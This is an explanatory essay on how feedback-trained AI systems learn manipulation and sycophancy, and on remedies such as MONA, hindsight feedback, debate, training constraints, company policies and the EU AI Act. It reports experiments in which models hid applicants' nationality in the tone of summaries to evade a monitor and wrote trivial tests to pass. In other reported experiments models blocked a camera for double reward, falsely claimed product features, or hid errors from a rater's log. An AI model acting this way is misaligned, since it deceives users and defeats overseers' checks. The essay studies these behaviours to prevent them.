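The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer understands and approves of each step. It earns nothing for setting up a later reward that the overseer didn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has no incentive to control states or rewards after the current step, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent may have an incentive to control all of them.

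Researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, in two tasks with two steps each. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote tests that were correct but so simple that a poor program could pass. With MONA, it scored lower in training but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

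In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The MONA model was about as accurate as a model can be without using nationality.

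The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In another loan experiment, the researchers based the approval of each summary on how well a fixed copy of the model decided after reading it. The trained model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this helped the copy. If an overseer waits for the full real outcome before giving approval, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

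MONA would remove the assistant's incentive to give up points now to make Alice easier to please next month. It wouldn't stop the assistant from flattering her in a single reply if that immediately raised its approval. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy, and that the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. They also accept that it may prevent agents from discovering good strategies that people don't understand, and they don't recommend it for current systems.

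*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small follow-up study, shows how performance can suffer when the overseer is imperfect. It uses a gridworld from the original work in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the data released with the original work, an ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes, while a MONA agent with perfect approval never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent.

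Heath replaced the perfect approval with the output of classifiers trained to predict intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent in these tests never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training, since these agents trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work. An agent that usually fails at the task may not have learned to cheat yet, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

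### Learning only from recorded data

A system that learns only from existing records can't influence the people who supply its evidence, and neither can one trained with single-round RLHF. Everitt and colleagues model agents that learn while they act, and expect many of their results to carry over in some form to training on recorded data.

A system can still learn from the records that changing people raises its score. Suppose the records include users whose ratings rose after an earlier assistant had spent weeks soothing their worries. A system trained on these records to maximise ratings over a whole year could learn to do the same to new users. Closing the live channel prevents the system from steering its own training data, but its objective still rewards influencing users. To remove that incentive, developers would also have to change the score, for instance by leaving out the effects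 of changes in users' preferences.

Imitation avoids this problem by training a system to copy recorded behaviour instead of maximising ratings. In the apple task, Uesato and colleagues trained an agent to copy a demonstrator using feedback it couldn't alter. It interfered with the blocks in 8 per cent of episodes and scored 14.0, close to the score of the agent with secure rewards. But an imitating system will also copy any manipulation in the records. And if developers collect new demonstrations from people who have been using the system, its actions can influence what it learns next. Uesato and colleagues leave this case for future work.

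Training on ratings from deployment likewise gives the assistant a reason to manipulate again. But without those ratings, it can't learn that Alice has developed an allergy or changed her mind about meat.

### Protection against correction

The table compares the designs. "Incentive left" means an incentive that the design doesn't rule out, though a particular system may never act on it.

| Design | Incentive removed | Incentive left | Main assumption |
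|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward optimisation, protective | To make the reward function more generous | To block corrections or falsify what the function sees | The function affects the world only through the agent and reveals nothing about it |
| Current-reward optimisation, accepting | To change the reward function or block corrections | To falsify what the function sees | The function affects the world only through the agent |
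| Direct learning | To bias the evidence | To extract more evidence, perhaps by force | Designers know how people's intentions produce evidence |
| Counterfactual learning | To influence which reward function it learns | To extract clues about what people would have said | The agent can predict what would have happened under the default |
| Path-specific objective | To use the delicate part of the world as a means | To influence everything else, with side effects on the delicate part | Side effects do little harm |
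| Decoupled approval | To inflate all ratings | To raise approval of particular actions | Tampering affects all ratings equally |
| MONA | To set up later rewards | To win approval for the present step by any means | The overseer can judge each step without seeing its outcome |
| Recorded data | To influence the people supplying the evidence | To repeat manipulation that the records reward | Developers don't add feedback from deployment |

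Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Suppose Alice can tell her assistant at any time to count sleep and energy as part of her health, and it adopts the new definition. An assistant that plans ahead could gain by discouraging her from making the change, or by suggesting a definition that is easier to satisfy. Its designers could prevent this by fixing the definition in advance, but then Alice couldn't correct it if they left something out.

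Everitt and colleagues suggest combining an uninfluenceable learning process with the accepting version of current-reward optimisation. The agent would plan as if its learning process would never change, so it would have no reason to resist people changing it. If the process began to ignore legitimate corrections, its designers could replace it with a fixed reward function that they update by hand.

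The agent's actions could still affect whether and how people changed the process, but the agent would ignore these effects when planning. It would therefore have no reason to keep the means of correction working or to tell anyone that the process needed changing. If it had some other reason to persuade Alice that everything was fine, such as saving her time, the process might never be corrected. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" while remaining easy to modify.

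## Reducing manipulation in systems trained on human feedback

Fixing an assistant's target in advance would stop users from correcting it, so developers will probably keep training language models on people's judgements. But they can make it harder for a model to get good judgements it doesn't deserve, for example by asking for those judgements later.

### Judging after the consequences

Alice usually rates a reply before she has acted on it. If her assistant recommends a meal kit, her rating reflects how good she expects the dinners to be, and the assistant's description shapes that expectation. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters what happens next before they rate the reply. Exposing real people to the results of bad advice would be costly and unethical, so a model simulates the user's decision and its outcome.

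The two kinds of rating depend on different beliefs:

rating on the spot = Σ (rater's belief in an outcome after the conversation) × (value of that outcome)

rating in hindsight = Σ (simulator's probability of an outcome) × (value of that outcome)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the kit is worth 1 to Alice if it is low in salt, −1 if it isn't, and 0 if she doesn't buy it. The assistant claims that the kit is low in salt, and she is 90 per cent convinced. Under immediate feedback, the claim scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while admitting that the kit is salty scores 0. A simulator that isn't given the claim might assign a 20 per cent chance that the kit is low in salt. Under hindsight feedback, the claim would then score an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is lower than the 0 for admitting that the kit is salty.

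Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. The assistant could see the price and eight features of three products. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but couldn't see the features. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and, for buying a suitable one, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and the rater, and the researchers trained the much smaller Llama-2-7B on its preferences. Both measures in the table run from −1 to 1.

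| What the rater knew | Average rating | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Also an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Also an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The assistant trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions had it. The same pattern appeared in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

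The researchers then showed 200 people replies from two versions of Llama-3-8B. Initially, people rated the standard version 3.74 out of 5 on average and the hindsight version 3.69. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the standard version averaged 2.65 and the hindsight version 3.71. The regret rate was 64 per cent with the standard version and 23 per cent with the hindsight version. Because the researchers assigned everyone's requirements, the study is good evidence about false claims but can't show what happens when an assistant changes what people want.

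The last row of the table is surprising because a model that supplies the simulation seems to be evaluating its own work. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate as long as the assistant's reply can't influence it. Developers can prevent that influence by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so that its errors are the same whatever the assistant tells the customer.

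Errors in the simulator can mislead the training even if they never change. If the simulator gave the salty kit a 60 per cent chance of being low in salt, buying it would average 0.2, and the assistant would again do better by selling it. An assistant can learn which products its simulator overrates, and a simulator built from the same model probably shares some of the assistant's misconceptions. The protection would also weaken if developers kept training the simulator on the ratings it helps to produce, because training would then reward overly optimistic predictions.

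Hindsight also reaches only as far as the simulation runs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each further step counts for γ times as much as the one before, then stopping after N steps can distort a comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, the limit is about 3.1 points after ten steps and less than 0.05 after fifty. With γ at 0.99, a better setting for slow harms like those of a poor diet, the limit is still about 60 points after fifty steps, out of a possible total of 100.

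A longer simulation wouldn't prevent the campaign against Alice's worries, because the mathematics of RLHS treats a person's preferences as fixed. If the assistant has talked Alice out of caring about her health, a faithful simulation shows her contentedly eating burgers, and she approves. Hindsight feedback therefore removes the reward for false promises, but the assistant can still be rewarded for changing the preferences of the person who will judge the result.

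### Helping the rater, or replacing her

Developers can also give the rater a second model that looks for flaws in a reply before she judges it. This could expose hidden failures, but only if the second model has access to information she lacks. In the software example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant redirects an error message so that it doesn't appear in the log the rater reads. A second model that reads the same log would have no new information, but one that can read every command would find the redirection.

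In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner, so each copy can win by exposing the other's false claims. This should make unfounded confidence less effective if false claims are easier to refute than to defend. Participants in the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which gives some reason for doubt. An equally fluent opponent would cancel the advantage of making more claims, but the judge would still have to decide which to believe. Debate also suits questions of fact better than questions about what Alice should care about, where both sides might say nothing false.

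A model can replace the human rater. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers against written principles, and its judgements train a fixed reward model. An assistant can't use weeks of soothing conversation to influence a grader it never talks to, and developers can instruct the grader to ignore compliments.

An AI model that evaluates another model can still be fooled. In the shop experiment, the rater was roughly ten times the size of the assistant, but when it saw only the conversation, it gave near-perfect ratings to advice that left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Telling the rater the outcome largely fixed the problem. Training also produced behavior that got past the monitor in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, and past the judge that Williams and colleagues used as a filter.

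A written principle helps only as far as the grader can tell when a reply breaks it. Developers could give a second grader different instructions and more information, and keep it out of training. If the training grader's scores rose while the second grader's fell, the model would probably be learning to tailor its replies to the training grader.

### Removing sycophancy from training

After the GPT-4o episode, an obvious remedy is to give users' thumbs-up ratings less weight or drop them. This prevents two kinds of manipulation that depend on those ratings, begging for good ratings and singling out the users who are easiest to please. It doesn't prevent models from learning flattery from other parts of their training.

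*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) shows how hard that flattery can be to find. Its experiments use the training recipe of OLMo 3, a language model whose developers publish their data and code. The training data pair answers from two "teacher" models, and the student learns to prefer one teacher's answers to the other's. The relevant measure is

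log (preferred teacher's rate of sycophantic agreement / other teacher's rate)

Across teachers from three model families, this number correlated strongly with how sycophantic the student became, even though each example looked neutral and contained no explicit sycophancy. Two methods for filtering out the responsible examples failed unless they removed a large part of the dataset. A company could therefore read through its preference data, find nothing wrong and still train a sycophantic model. Testing the teachers before using them looks more promising than inspecting their answers one at a time.

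Another approach is to constrain training rather than change the data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers. It derives the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF result without being more sycophantic than the starting model. In the example of Alice's meal plan, the constraint would keep flattery at the starting model's 50 per cent, however strong the optimisation. This prevents training from amplifying sycophancy but doesn't remove what the model already had. Developers also still need a reliable way to recognise sycophantic answers.

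Fine-tuning can reduce the starting level. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes an earlier method in which developers generate questions and answers that separate whether a claim is true from whether the user believes it. Training on them significantly lowered sycophancy on new prompts. In another method, researchers built a probe that reads signs of sycophancy from a reward model's activations, and used its reading to correct the reward:

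corrected reward = original reward − weight × probe's reading

Using the corrected reward to choose the best of a model's answers made the output of several open models less sycophantic. This is a mild test of the probe, because the model isn't trained against it. A model trained against the probe for long enough might learn kinds of flattery that the probe misses. *A Few Bad Neurons* instead uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, to find the features related to sycophancy and fine-tune on those.

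### Disagreement for its own sake

Training a model not to give in to users can also make it ignore good reasons to change its answer. Suppose Alice's assistant recommends lentils, and she replies that her doctor has put her on a low-potassium diet. The assistant should change its advice, but if its training punished every change of mind after an objection, it might recommend lentils again. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of this side effect and argues that training against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to update. A test that counts only how often a model abandons a correct answer would give a perfect score to an assistant that never changes its answers. Developers also need to count how often a model keeps a wrong answer after someone gives it a good reason to change.

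In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) measure how much a model's agreement changes when a question's wording leans towards an answer and then against it. The content stays the same, so the framing causes the shift. In the six models they tested, the shift grew as the wording expressed more certainty. A journalist ran a similar test on ChatGPT for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*. The chatbot agreed only in part when told that social media had made people happier, but replied "Broadly, yes" when told the opposite in a new conversation.

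Instructing the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Bhalla and Gligorić had more success by getting a model to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero in all the models without making them ignore real evidence. The method works while the model is answering, so it can be added to a model that has already been trained, but the next round of training will still reward flattery.

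People also worry that a less sycophantic model will be colder, but a model doesn't have to be cold to be honest. An assistant can tell Alice kindly that her meal plan lacks protein. Warmth does carry some risk, since Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in a 2026 *Nature* paper that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a neutral tone did not significantly weaken the effect of flattery on people's judgements, so users would lose something if the warmth were removed and gain very little protection.

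### What companies have promised

In its second account of the GPT-4o episode, in May 2025, OpenAI committed to treating issues such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when trials with users look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add an opt-in trial before some launches. These changes address the mistake OpenAI made in April but leave the decision to launch with the company.

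OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which describes how the company's models should behave, says OpenAI will not allow them to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. This rule mainly concerns what people do with a model. The document also tells models not to be sycophantic, which is closer to the problem of learned flattery. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced tests that measure how well models follow the document, so OpenAI can at least check for a gap between the rules and the models' behaviour.

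Anthropic publishes a comparable document for Claude, *Claude’s constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. They treat it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence them. An assistant that followed this rule could teach Alice to love lentils, but it would have trouble explaining why it soothed her just before asking for stars. Anthropic says in *Claude’s new constitution* that the constitution directly shapes training, but that the model's outputs might not always live up to it.

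Google DeepMind has instead set a capability threshold. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an "exploratory" level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, so that one could reasonably expect severe additional harm. Before releasing such a model, the company must develop and test safeguards, write a safety case and have an internal body accept the remaining risk. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of the four risk areas the framework covers.

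Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation would miss most of the manipulation that feedback training produces. The framework covers manipulation as deliberate misuse of a model by a person, and it sets the threshold at large-scale harm. An assistant that learns to flatter millions of people slightly might never reach it. The risk assessment may also consider whether a competitor's similar model has weaker safeguards, since releasing another model then adds less risk. If several companies reasoned this way, each could cite the others to justify a release. In an outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes parts of the update but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

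Outside tests of persuasion suggest uneven progress. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tested tried to persuade people in about a quarter of cases involving clearly harmful topics, according to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 later came close to zero, while Google's Gemini got worse. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Also, a model that refuses to argue for something harmful may still flatter its users.

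### The European ban

The European Union has gone further than voluntary rules. Article 5 of its AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people, if four conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
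- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its turnover.

One flattering reply to Alice would almost certainly fall outside the ban, because it does too little harm. The ban might cover a long campaign that led someone with a serious illness to abandon her diet. It can apply even if nobody intended the distorting effect, so it can reach systems that learn manipulation by trial and error. But the technique must be subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully" manipulative, and it is less clear when "purposefully" describes a habit that no designer chose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that conduct outside the ban may still break other laws, such as the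 EU's data protection rules.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it have applied only since 2 August 2026. In May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), member states were still designating the authorities responsible. Most of those consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices, partly because they had little experience of applying it. The Commission thinks the existing bans could already cover the most harmful self-help chatbots, and it plans to monitor them and AI companions closely. As of early October 2026, no authority appears to have announced a decision against a manipulative AI system under Article 5.

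Two other sets of rules took effect in August. The EU's AI Office can now demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to test the models, require corrections and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). That access could help outsiders check what a company's training rewards. Certain systems must also disclose that they are AI. This is unlikely to help much against flattery, because Cheng and colleagues found that labelling a reply as AI-written did not significantly change its effect on people's judgements.

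### Whether users would leave

All of these measures face a commercial objection. People like agreeable assistants, so a company that makes its assistant less agreeable may lose customers to one that doesn't. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give good evidence of this preference. But they measured only whether people intended to return after a single session, which is a weak guide to whether people will cancel a service months later.

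The shop study suggests that honesty need not lower people's ratings much, even at first. Their immediate ratings averaged 3.74 and 3.69, a gap that chance could easily explain with about 100 people per version. Once they knew how their purchases had turned out, they clearly preferred the honest model. A shop has a financial reason to care, because customers who regret a purchase return it.

The argument is weaker for an assistant whose bad advice takes years to do harm or never visibly fails. If Alice doesn't connect her declining health with the assistant that told her not to worry, the flattering product keeps its advantage. Users also don't all want the same thing. TechRadar found that some ChatGPT users on Reddit said the chatbot flattered them much less than before, while others said it was as bad as ever.

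A company could measure the commercial cost of reducing sycophancy by giving a random group of new users the less sycophantic model and comparing how many in each group still use the service after six months. It should also ask both groups how the advice turned out. Retention alone could make the sycophantic model look successful if users stayed because they had come to depend on it.
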